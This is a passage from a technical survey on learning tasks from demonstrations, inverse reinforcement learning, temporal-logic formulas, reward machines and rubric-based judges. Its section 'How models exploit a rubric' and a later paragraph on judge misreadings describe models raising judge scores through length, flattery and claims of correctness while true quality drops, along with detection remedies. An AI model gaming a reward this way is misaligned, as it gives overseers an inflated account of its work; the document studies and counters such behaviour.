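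Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learned policy drives, the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the program adds these labels to its data and trains again. The data then include states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes. The bound becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the states the learned policy visits. If the expert can always get back on course with a loss of 3, the bound for the same ε and T is 3 instead of 100. On the ravine road u can be close to 100, so DAgger's bound can be about as large as before.

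### When the length of a run stops mattering

For years these results suggested that cloning was a poor method for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this depends on what is held fixed. They count whole runs instead of single steps. If the clone and the expert start in the same state and encounter the same random events, their runs are identical until they first disagree. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and the clone's expected loss is at most this probability times R, the range of the total reward.

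Demonstrations limit that probability directly. A policy that disagreed with the expert in 5% of runs would have less than a 1% chance of matching 90 demonstrations in full, however long they were. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where J is the expected total reward, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions there are 4¹⁰⁰ stationary deterministic policies. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, about 11,300 demonstrations guarantee, with 90% probability, a success rate within 0.1 of the expert's. The number is the same for runs of 100 steps and runs of 10,000.

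This doesn't contradict the older bound. If 5% of 100-step runs contain an error, the clone makes one first mistake per 2,000 steps, a far lower rate than the 1% in the earlier example. Longer demonstrations also contain more examples of what the expert does. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss did not grow with the length of the run. But the result depends on conditions, most of which fail in some common application.

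| Condition | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- |
| The total reward has a fixed range | If every step can earn up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to T |
| The policy uses the same parameters at every step | The loss gains another factor of T |
| The expert never acts at random | If every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² |
| The learner can represent the expert's policy | Errors grow with T even with unlimited data |
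| The clone can match the expert's actions exactly | Errors can grow exponentially with T |

The fourth condition often fails when a small network learns from a large one or from a person. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies this failure in language models, which learn by cloning when they predict the next piece of a text. If no model available to the learner matches the source, any training objective based on such prediction amplifies the error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

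*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner that can question the expert during its own runs only has to represent how good each action is, not the expert's choices. This benefit has little to do with T. Suppose a courier picks between two equally fast routes according to some complicated habit. A small network may be unable to reproduce the habit, but it could easily learn that both routes take ten minutes. A learner with only recordings can't, in general, avoid having to represent the expert's choices. In the paper's experiments, the new algorithm beat both cloning and DAgger, by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

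The last condition fails for most robots. A clone almost never picks exactly the expert's steering angle, so every run contains a disagreement and the run-counting argument gives no useful guarantee. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a smooth, deterministic clone can make errors that grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. If a deviation grew by 10% at each step, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

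Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. The result therefore also applies to programs that infer a reward from the same demonstrations, unless they can experiment in the environment. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that simple cloning works with more varied demonstrations, if the expert's trajectories spread over enough of the space around the intended path.

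Most current robots use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a series of actions and carries out several of them before taking a new observation. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), sufficiently long chunks keep the error from growing with the length of the run if the system is stable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) examined chunking on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking. The human's action was easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. So people don't act on the current state alone, and a policy that imitates them using only the current state misses part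 of what they were doing.

### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that the expert appears to maximise. This reward is meant to make sense even in situations where copied actions don't. IRL also spares the designer from writing a reward function. Writing one is hard even for putting a peg in a hole using camera images, an example from *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

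Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). If rewards depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly when

Σ P(s, π(s), s′)V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′)V(s′) for every state s and action a

where the sums run over the next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under π. Because V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, these are linear inequalities, and they always have many solutions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions the silliest one, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Less silly ones remain too. If a car always stays at home, any reward that is at least as high for home as for the station will explain it. The driver may like being at home, dislike the station or not care about either. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the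 observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which is a sensible tie-breaker but isn't evidence about what the expert wanted.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, gets more out of the data by assuming that the expert is slightly unreliable. The probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = w(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is its return, w(τ) is the product of its transition probabilities, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two routes have returns of 2 and 1 and chance plays no part, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time. Conversely, if the expert takes one route 90% of the time, its return must be higher by log 9, or about 2.2. Zero reward now fails, because it predicts that the expert takes both routes equally often. The name comes from the way one derives the formula. Among all distributions that match the average features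 of the demonstrations, such as their length or number of turns, it is the one that assumes the least about everything else.

Even unlimited data from such an expert leaves the reward open. In the step-by-step version of the model, the expert takes action a in state s with some probability π(a|s). Choose any number V(s) for each state and let

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′)V(s′)

Every reward of this form produces exactly the observed behaviour. The terms with V are a potential-based bonus, so we cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the expert's reward contained one. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this is the only ambiguity, and that adding demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant. Joar Skalse and colleagues later argued for judging such ambiguity by what the reward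 will be used for.

The same demonstrations can fit several reward functions, which may differ only by bonuses that don't change which policy is best in the original environment. This ambiguity is harmless if the agent is trained in that environment. It can cause mistakes in a new one, because the bonuses depend on the old transition probabilities. Suppose an expert always turns left at a junction, where the left road leads to a petrol station. A reward for turning left and a reward for reaching the station explain this equally well. If somebody swaps the roads, a car trained with the first reward will still turn left, away from the station.

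*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to recharge without touching lava. Maximum-entropy IRL produced a reward that worked well in the original grid. After one charging tile was removed, the path with the highest return under the same reward went through the lava, although there was a safe path to another charger. One hand-made grid can't show how often this happens, but here it happened after a small change, even though the expert's demonstrations were fine.

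A wrong model of the expert can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose someone with a discount factor γ of 0.5 takes a prize worth 1 now over a prize worth 3 in two steps, because the delay reduces the later prize's value to 0.75. A program that assumes γ is 0.9 will infer that the later prize is worth less than 1/0.81, or about 1.23, before discounting. An agent trained on that estimate might pick the smaller prize even when it could have either one immediately. More demonstrations of the same choice would only make the program more confident in its estimate.

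### Doing as well as the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), avoid much of this problem by giving up on finding the true reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and closeness to other cars, with unknown weights w. A policy's expected return is then

V(π) = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If the agent's totals match the expert's, its return matches too, whatever the weights are. Suppose the expert's totals are 8 for progress and 0.2 for tailgating, and the agent's are 7.9 and 0.25. With weights between −1 and 1, their returns differ by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

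The algorithm searches for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small advantage. The guarantee holds even if the final weights are quite unlike the expert's.

Matching an expert's average feature values guarantees that an agent does as well as the expert only if the list of features is complete. If an expert slows down near schools and the only features are speed and collisions, an agent can match the expert's average speed by slowing down somewhere else. Averages can also fail to capture the task. Suppose an expert driver visits a petrol station exactly once per run, and the only feature is the number of visits. An agent that goes twice in half its runs and never in the others has the same average. Adding the feature "exactly one visit"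 would prevent this, but a designer who can supply that feature has already specified the task.

### Inferring a rule

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues infer such a rule from the demonstrations instead. They adapt the maximum-entropy model so that the return is replaced by a single fact, whether the run satisfies the rule. A candidate's score then depends on two numbers: the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, and the share of runs that would satisfy it if the agent acted at random. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, its likelihood is proportional to

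(1/q)ⁿ

where q is the random share and n the number of demonstrations. Five demonstrations favour a rule with q = 0.5 over a rule that is always true by a factor of 32. For a rule with q = 0.01, the factor is ten billion.

They tested this on the robot that recharges and avoids lava, which now also had to learn not to recharge while wet. Five demonstrations showed it going to a drying tile between the water and the charger. The program took about 95 seconds to pick the intended formula from 930 candidates. Under that formula, a robot that has been in the water must not recharge until it has visited a drying tile. The robot could join this to its existing rule with "and", so a policy that satisfied both would stay out of the lava even after somebody removed a charging tile. Two reward functions can't be combined as safely, because the result depends on their relative sizes.

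The scoring favours rules that are too strict, because random behaviour satisfies them less often. The highest possible score goes to "follow one of exactly these five paths". The program avoided that rule because the researchers had left it out of the 930 candidates. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) searches the much larger space of automata, but still relies on a small number of predefined propositions.

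Several formulas will often fit a handful of demonstrations, and committing to one is risky. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, keep all the candidates and give each a probability. Their robot had to lay a table with eight objects, and the only constraint on the order was that the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl had to be stacked. After 30 demonstrations the robot had 25 candidate formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely.

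They compared several ways of acting on such a list of formulas. The "minimum regret" method gave a reward equal to the total probability of the formulas that a run satisfied, minus that of the formulas it violated. Other versions kept only the most likely formulas. Each policy laid the table 20,000 times in simulation.

| Formulas the robot tried to satisfy | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders used |
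| --- | --- | --- |
| The most likely one | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| The three most likely | 13 | 4,882 |
| The four most likely | 5 | 4,253 |
| All 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, so a robot that followed only that formula failed half the time. Adding two more formulas removed almost all the failures. But caution made the robot less flexible, and the most careful one used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders. This hardly matters when setting a dinner table, but a robot that follows 24 rules nobody intended could be very slow at other jobs. The method also doesn't protect unlikely rules when formulas conflict. In another example, the robot ignored two formulas with a combined probability of 20% because a third, incompatible with both, had a probability of 80%. That would have been a bad choice if one of the two had been a safety rule.

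### Asking the teacher

More demonstrations don't necessarily correct a rule that is too strict. If a teacher happens to put down the fork first every time, each repetition makes "fork first" look more like a requirement. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) shows this in simulation, where a program that learned only from demonstrations could become confident of the wrong formula. The paper's robot instead performs the run whose probability of being acceptable, under its current beliefs, is closest to 50%, and asks the teacher whether it was acceptable. With the same total number of runs, this brought its beliefs closer to the true formula than demonstrations alone did.

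They then asked 27 people to teach a real robot to lay a table, using two demonstrations and three such questions. The robot made no mistakes in any of the later test runs. Its beliefs had a mean similarity of 0.86 to the true formula, where 1 means that all the clauses match, and a median of 0.83. On the harder of the two tasks, which had optional cutlery and a forbidden plate, the robot's most likely formula was exactly right for only two of six teachers, compared with 14 of 21 on the other task. A robot can therefore behave correctly in a few tests and still have the wrong rule. The tables also had only five objects, and the method assumes that teachers never mislabel a run.

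### What the expert never did

Prohibitions are difficult to teach by example because a demonstration shows only what the expert did. Suppose a hospital robot learns from ten deliveries by couriers, none of which used the north corridor. If couriers who were free to use it would do so half the time, there is less than a 0.1% chance that all ten deliveries would avoid it, so something is probably keeping them out. If they would use it only once in a hundred deliveries, there is a 90% chance that all ten would avoid it anyway, so its absence is almost no evidence of a rule. To infer a rule, the robot therefore needs to know how often couriers would use the corridor without one, which the deliveries don't show.

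Even when the couriers are clearly avoiding the corridor, the robot can't tell why from their ten trajectories. The corridor may be off limits, slightly slower or blocked by a cleaning trolley that week, and any of these would produce the same trajectories. But the reason matters on the day the south corridor is closed, when the robot should wait if the avoided corridor is off limits and use it if it is only slower.

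Each method relies on its own assumptions in situations the expert never demonstrated. A clone's actions there depend on how its network generalises. If no route in the training building passes water, IRL can give water any weight and explain the demonstrations equally well. A program that infers formulas can't distinguish "never enter water" from having no rule about water. DAgger and the table-laying robot can ask, but mostly about situations they have already reached, and it would be dangerous to let a car skid on a mountain road so that an expert could label the correct response. A person could tell the robot beforehand to keep out of the corridor because patients are sleeping there.

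## What do written instructions add, and what do they leave open?

The instruction "keep out of the north corridor because patients are sleeping there" gives a hospital robot a prohibition that ten recorded deliveries could not convey. The stated reason also helps in new cases, since it suggests that the robot may use the corridor again once the patients have left. Almost anyone can write or check such an instruction. But a learning algorithm can't maximise a sentence, so a program first has to turn it into a form such as a formula, a reward function or a judge's score, and has to guess whatever the writer left out.

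Take the instruction "fill up once, then keep away from the station" for the petrol-station car. It looks equivalent to the formula for exactly one visit, but it isn't. Suppose the car arrives, finds every pump in use, goes home and comes back later to fill up. Most people would accept this, although the car has made two visits. They wouldn't accept a car that stops at the station once without buying petrol. If p means "the car is at the station" and f means "the car has just finished filling up", a better translation is

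(¬f) U (f ∧ X G ¬p)

The formula requires the car to finish filling up at some point and never to be at the station from the next step on. Even this involves a guess, because the writer may have meant "keep away until the tank is nearly empty", which the formula doesn't allow.

### Translating an instruction into a formula

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) splits the translation into three steps. Suppose someone asks a drone to go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank. A language model picks out the two phrases that name places, and a program matches them with the closest entries in a map database. Letters then replace the phrases, so the instruction becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B". Another model translates this into the temporal logic formula F A ∧ (¬A U B), and the program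 puts the places back in. Because the translating model receives letters instead of place names, the system, Lang2LTL, can work in a new city without new training.

Lang2LTL translated 82% of commands correctly in 21 cities that were new to it, but only 49% and 78% on two sets of commands that earlier researchers had crowdsourced. Its translation model had the most trouble with kinds of formula that were missing from its training data. If the map contains two places that match a phrase equally well, Lang2LTL picks one at random. In a town with two similar petrol stations, it might send the car to the wrong one, and the formula wouldn't reveal the mistake.

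Many of the errors come from grounding, which means matching words with the right things in the world. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested NL2TL, another system from 2023, on three new sets of instructions. When the instructions already had placeholders for the facts they mentioned, NL2TL translated all of them correctly. When a full system also had to find the phrases and match them with a described world, accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. For instance, a warehouse robot had to work out that "the long chair" was the object listed as a bench. The matching relied on small models from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are better evidence of where errors arise than of how common they are now.

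In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) designed a translator to run on a robot without an internet connection. For familiar kinds of task, the translator answers a fixed list of multiple-choice questions, such as which place, if any, the instruction says to avoid. A program then assembles the answers into a formula. For more complicated formulas, the translator chooses one symbol at a time. They compared it with other models on three tests, counting a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula.

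| Translator | Errands with numbered places and objects | Unfamiliar formula structures | Commands for a mine rover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model with extra training | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Best of 20 small language models without it | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

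The rover's commands combine eleven known patterns, such as patrolling a tunnel or leaving the blast zone in time, and the best translators rarely mistranslate them. The sentences in the middle column combine temporal operators in less familiar ways, and even the largest models mistranslate about one in four. Schön and colleagues' translator always produces a valid formula, which prevents syntax errors, but a mistranslation is then as well-formed as a correct translation and can't be detected from its syntax.

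Asking a model to try again doesn't always expose a misreading. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 free-form requirements to six language models, which made five attempts at each. On average, about 75% of attempts were right. For the hardest requirement the figure was 17%, and four of the six models never got it right. Someone who took a majority vote among those four models' answers could have ended up confident in a wrong translation.

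Example runs are a better check. English and colleagues supply one run that should satisfy each formula and one that should violate it. In their traffic-light set, 60.8% of NL2TL's formulas classified both runs correctly and 60.1% were correct translations, so two runs were enough to expose nearly all the wrong ones. However, the researchers built these runs from the correct formulas, which an ordinary user doesn't have. A user can still describe a few important cases. For example, the car that comes back because the pumps were busy and the car that stops without buying petrol would together show that "exactly one visit" is the wrong translation.

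A formula keeps the order of events and the prohibitions in an instruction, and a planner can check whether it can satisfy them. When Liu and colleagues tried Lang2LTL on a four-legged robot, the planner aborted on 12 impossible commands. A rival system, which had a language model write the plan as Python code, did not detect that they were impossible.

### Having a language model write the reward

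A language model can also write the reward function. Eureka, a system from 2023, had a model write reward code, trained policies on it, and then had the model improve the code based on how those policies behaved. This automates the trial and error that human designers already use. For the car, the code might give 10 for filling up and subtract 5 for each later visit, but the instruction doesn't determine either number.

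More recent systems have the model write a reward machine, which needs fewer such guesses. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the machine, along with Python code that detects the relevant events and a short description of what to do in each memory state. Another model criticises the draft, and a person can correct it. The policy receives the description of the current state in numerical form, so an agent that has learned to "pick up a blue key" in one task can reuse the skill when a new machine contains a similar description.

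An experiment tested this in a world like the game Minecraft, where an agent needs wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. With the machine generated by the language model, which rewarded these intermediate steps, the agent consistently completed the sequence. With a reward only for the diamond, the same algorithm made minimal progress. This shows that a language model can supply useful intermediate rewards. It is weaker evidence that the model can interpret a vague instruction, because it is clear what counts as having a diamond.

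*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) compared the generated machines with machines written by experts on 12 tasks, such as "pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box", with ten attempts at each. The language model's machine was equivalent to the expert's in 114 of the 120 attempts. The other six were malformed, which a program can detect before training starts. When the model received the experts' list of propositions, all 120 were right. So writing the machine is close to a solved problem for short, precise instructions.

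Detecting the events is harder. Creus Castanver and colleagues' code reads them from the simulator, which a robot in a real building can't do. Parac and Ardon instead use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to label each proposition true or false in a camera image. In one task, a robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. It succeeded in 53% of runs when trained on the model's labels and in 97% when trained on perfect ones. The gap arose because the model was bad at detecting whether the drawer and window were closed.

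To limit such damage, their method keeps a probability for each memory state, as Dewidar and Umili's does, and uses facts about the world, such as that a locked drawer can't be open. This raised the success rate on the task of opening both the drawer and the window from 59% to 98%. The policies in these experiments learned from the experts' machines, not the generated ones, but that probably made little difference given how often the two were equivalent.

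### Learning what the words refer to

To use any formula or machine, an agent needs to know what "red" or "at the station" looks like. It could learn this from recordings of whole tasks paired with descriptions, but there are far too many possible tasks to record. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) teach the agent only the basic words and use logic to combine them into tasks.

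The agent starts with a small set of recorded trajectories in which each state has labels such as "red" or "triangle". From these it learns to recognise each proposition and to estimate how close it is to making that proposition true or false. Its progress towards "red and triangle" is the smaller of its estimates for "red" and for "triangle", and its progress towards "red or triangle" is the larger. With five propositions, the agent learns only ten such estimates, but they give it a rough measure of progress for all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) logical combinations. A reward machine puts these combinations in order, and the agent trains on rewards that it calculates for itself.

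In a simulated room with two drawers and three boxes, a robot learned to pick up all three boxes in order, though no recording showed it touching more than one. It also learned to hold up a red box for about twice as long as in the best recording. Policies that imitated the recordings, given a description of the whole task, scored zero on all three tasks in this room. So did a policy trained on a learned reward model for whole tasks. Its return was high according to the reward model, but its true return stayed near zero.

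The comparison covers two simulated worlds in which a program supplied the labels. In a real building, a person would have to supply them. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the propositions can be ambiguous. If every picture labelled "at the station" shows a car beside a pump, the agent has to guess whether driving across the forecourt counts as being at the station.

### Asking a judge for a score

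A designer can give an instruction to a model that scores behaviour directly, rather than translating the instruction. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that takes two camera images and a description of the goal, and outputs a score. They trained it on 24 simulated tasks with known rewards to pick the better of two situations. On new recordings, it was right more than 80% of the time when the true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, partly because an object in the gripper and an object just slipping out of it look nearly the same.

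This judge evaluates only the present, so, like a Markov reward, it can't account for whether the car has already filled up. Krack and colleagues suggest changing the description during the run, for example from "go to the station" to "keep away from it". A separate mechanism, such as a reward machine, then has to determine when to switch.

Parac and Ardon compared their reward machine method with two others that gave a vision-language model the whole instruction and asked it to judge success or progress. Reward machines led to a higher success rate on all 12 tasks. For "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", the rate was 100% with the reward machine, and 14% and 31% with the other two methods. All three methods used the same vision-language model, so the difference came from asking it simpler questions and storing the answers.

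For language models, the judge can usually read everything the agent wrote, and the designer can give it a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such lists into rewards for reinforcement learning. If sₖ is 1 when an answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion, a common form of the reward is

r = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

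Checking an answer against a known solution is a special case of grading with a rubric, in which the rubric has only one criterion. Rubrics with more criteria can also grade medical advice, essays and other work that has no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, adds that they are also useful when an answer key exists, for instance to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

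Suppose a judge reads a log of the car's trips, where "fills up" has a weight of 3 and "does not return after filling up" has a weight of 2.

| Behaviour | Score with weights 3 and 2 | Score with weights 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fills up once and stays away | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps going back to fill up | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Never leaves home | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The right behaviour ranks first either way, so the weights do no harm if training succeeds. If training falls short, the weights determine which failure ranks higher, which the instruction doesn't cover. The last row contains another guess, because a judge could equally decide that a car that never filled up gets no credit for staying away afterwards.

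### How models exploit a rubric

The score from a judge is another scalar reward, and a model can learn to raise it without doing better work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and claims that the answer is correct. If training lowers true quality from 0.7 to 0.6 but raises the contribution of bias from 0.1 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

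A second judge can reveal when a model is exploiting a weakness in the judge that supplies its reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger model from a different family also grades the answers every 20 training steps. The researchers look for a gap between the two judges' scores that grows during training. They ignore the size of the gap itself, since one judge may simply give higher scores. This method works only if the stronger judge doesn't share the weakness that the model is exploiting.

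A better judge doesn't make up for what a rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after training. Strong judges preferred the trained version when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they assessed the answers without it. The model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of unlisted qualities such as accuracy, relevance and brevity. The judges could apparently recognise a good answer, but using the written criteria led them to prefer a different one.

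There are several partial remedies. Rubric dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training begins. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that carefully designed checks reduced reward hacking in coding agents, but concluded that no fixed reward function stays effective as the agent becomes more capable. That conclusion rests on one company's experiments rather than a proof, though it fits Skalse and colleagues' result that hardly any proxy is unhackable.

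### Documents that describe how a model should behave

AI companies also write long documents about the behaviour they want in general, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. In these documents, the companies explain priorities and reasons in ordinary language, and ask the model to consider what a person means by a request instead of following the wording blindly. A model that had learned this well might let the car return to the station when the pumps were busy, even if no one had written a rule for it.

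Written instructions can enter training in more than one way. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then trains on the improved versions. Next, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices train a reward model for reinforcement learning. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, a model learns the text of safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. A judge that can read the rules supplies the reward.

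Both methods therefore rely on a judge at some stage, and can inherit its biases. The documents preserve more of the designers' reasoning than a rubric or formula does, but somebody still has to decide what they imply when two principles conflict. Because both companies publish their documents, outsiders can look for behaviour that contradicts the text. This is hard to do at scale without another model to interpret the text, and if that model misreads a principle the same way the training judge did, the check will miss the resulting violations.

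### Can a capable reader fill the gaps?

People routinely follow vague instructions. A driver told to "fill up once, then keep away from the station" knows what petrol is for and doesn't need to ask whether the instruction still applies in ten years. Strong language models have much of the same background knowledge, so one might expect ambiguity to matter less as they improve.

In Schön and colleagues' tests, none of the 20 small models without extra training got more than 34% of a rover's commands right, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 97%. Creus Castanver and colleagues had models of various sizes write reward machines for 1,000 tasks, and the larger models were clearly more reliable, at least according to the language model that marked the results.

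But in all of these tests, someone started with a definite formula or task and put it into words, so the tests measure how well a model recovers a meaning that already exists. Real instructions are often vague because the writer hasn't decided what they want. Even a capable reader can't tell from the text which of two identical stations the writer meant, or how many minutes of delay are worth a litre of petrol, but it can notice that the instruction leaves this open and ask. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, language models often gained nothing from a detailed description of the target reward, which suggests that trade-offs like the one between delay and petrol are hard to convey even when the writer has settled them.

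The timing of the reading also matters. A model that translates an instruction into a formula does so once, before training starts, and a person can check the result. The agent may later exploit a mistake in the formula, but it can't influence the translation. A judge reads the agent's output thousands or millions of times during training, and training favours any answer the judge overrates. Suppose a judge misreads one answer in a thousand, giving it 1 when honest work earns 0.8. This would barely change the average score on ordinary answers, but the agent can learn to produce that kind of answer every time.

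This is a good reason to use a formula or a reward machine for a job like the car's, where the instruction can be made precise. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a kind reply to a grieving customer, so a company training a model on that task has to rely on a human or artificial judge.

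## How can rules, demonstrations, instructions and rewards be combined?

Rules, demonstrations and rewards each leave out something that the others can supply. The formula (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p) requires the car to visit the petrol station exactly once, but it doesn't give a route, and a ten-hour trip satisfies it as well as a ten-minute one. A recording of an expert shows a good route, but not which parts of the drive were essential. A reward for saving fuel ranks the trips that the formula treats as equal, but with that reward alone, the car would stay at home. Once a program has translated it, an instruction in ordinary words can state a requirement, describe a route or rank trips.

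Adding a formula to a demonstration can work much better than using the demonstration alone. The program that copied an expert driver's choices from the current state alone usually failed the petrol-station task, because the current state doesn't show whether the car has already been there. The program can fix this by first running the recording through the formula's automaton and adding the memory state to each step. In the new recording, the expert drove off in (s₀, q₀) and always stayed put in (s₀, q₁), so a program that copies those choices from a single demonstration visits the station exactly once every time.

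### Learning how to satisfy a formula

Li, Ma and Belta (2018), in *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, added memory states to recordings in this way for a robot arm that had to reach a red, a green and a blue disk in that order. The network first learned to copy 50 human demonstrations. It then learned by reinforcement, adjusting its weights to reduce

L = L_RL + λL_copy

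L_RL is low when the policy picks actions with a high estimated return, and L_copy measures how far its actions are from the expert's. The weight λ fell from 0.8 to 0.1 during training, so the demonstrations mattered most at the start. The reward at each step was a margin that rose as the arm got closer to triggering the automaton's next change of state.

With the automaton's reward and demonstrations, the trained arm finished in 36.5 steps on average. With a hand-written reward and the same demonstrations, it took 100 steps, which was the time limit. The hand-written reward also tracked progress, but the policy trained on it did not receive the memory state as an input, which may explain much of the difference. The automaton's reward without demonstrations led to 35.7 steps, so the demonstrations did not improve the final policy, though they made training faster and steadier.

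Sometimes an agent can't learn from a formula because the formula is too coarse. Its goal region might include a dead end, for example. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present a program, AutoSpec, that looks for a stricter formula φ′ such that

φ′ implies φ, and the learned policy satisfies φ′ with probability at least p

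AutoSpec splits the task into steps, such as getting from one room to another without touching a wall. When the agent keeps failing at a step, AutoSpec examines its runs and tries four repairs in turn:

- It removes parts of the goal region that no run reached, and adds places where runs failed to the area to avoid.
- It adds a waypoint near the middle of the successful runs.
- It restricts the step to starting points from which runs succeeded.
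- It looks for a detour through another part of the task.

In one test, part of the goal region was a trap, and removing that part raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In a world of 100 rooms, the repairs raised the success rate of the learning algorithm DiRL from almost 0 to about 60%. They did not help another algorithm, LSTS, which spread its exploration so thinly that it never completed some steps, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from.

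Because φ′ implies φ, AutoSpec can't make the formula more permissive. It can't correct a wrong formula either. If the designer wrote "visit the station" but meant "fill up", every refinement will still allow a visit without buying petrol.

### Grading demonstrations with formulas

Demonstrations vary in quality, and formulas can help a program decide which ones to trust. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, score each demonstration d using ρᵢ(d), its margin on rule i:

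score(d) = Σ wᵢρᵢ(d)

The weights come from a priority graph that the user draws. In a small grid example, the rules in order of priority were to avoid obstacles, reach the goal and reach it quickly, which gave weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a demonstration satisfies the rules, the program assigns its states rewards that increase towards the goal. If it breaks a hard rule, for example by hitting an obstacle, the program assigns the demonstration's score only to the states where this happened, which should act as a penalty. The program then adds up the rewards from all the demonstrations, giving more weight to the better ones.

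On a 5×5 grid, this method needed three demonstrations, one of them bad, while a maximum-entropy IRL algorithm needed 70 good ones. On an 8×8 version of Frozen Lake, this method needed five and the IRL algorithm needed 800. The comparison mostly shows how much information a formula provides, because the formulas identified the obstacles and the goal, which the IRL algorithm had to infer.

The weights don't guarantee a penalty for breaking a hard rule. A demonstration with margins of −0.1, 1 and 1 scores about 0.27, so the collision state would get a positive reward. A separate check makes this less dangerous by ending every training run as soon as the agent breaks a hard rule.

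### Maximising reward subject to a rule

When the designer has both a formula φ and a reward, a natural objective is to

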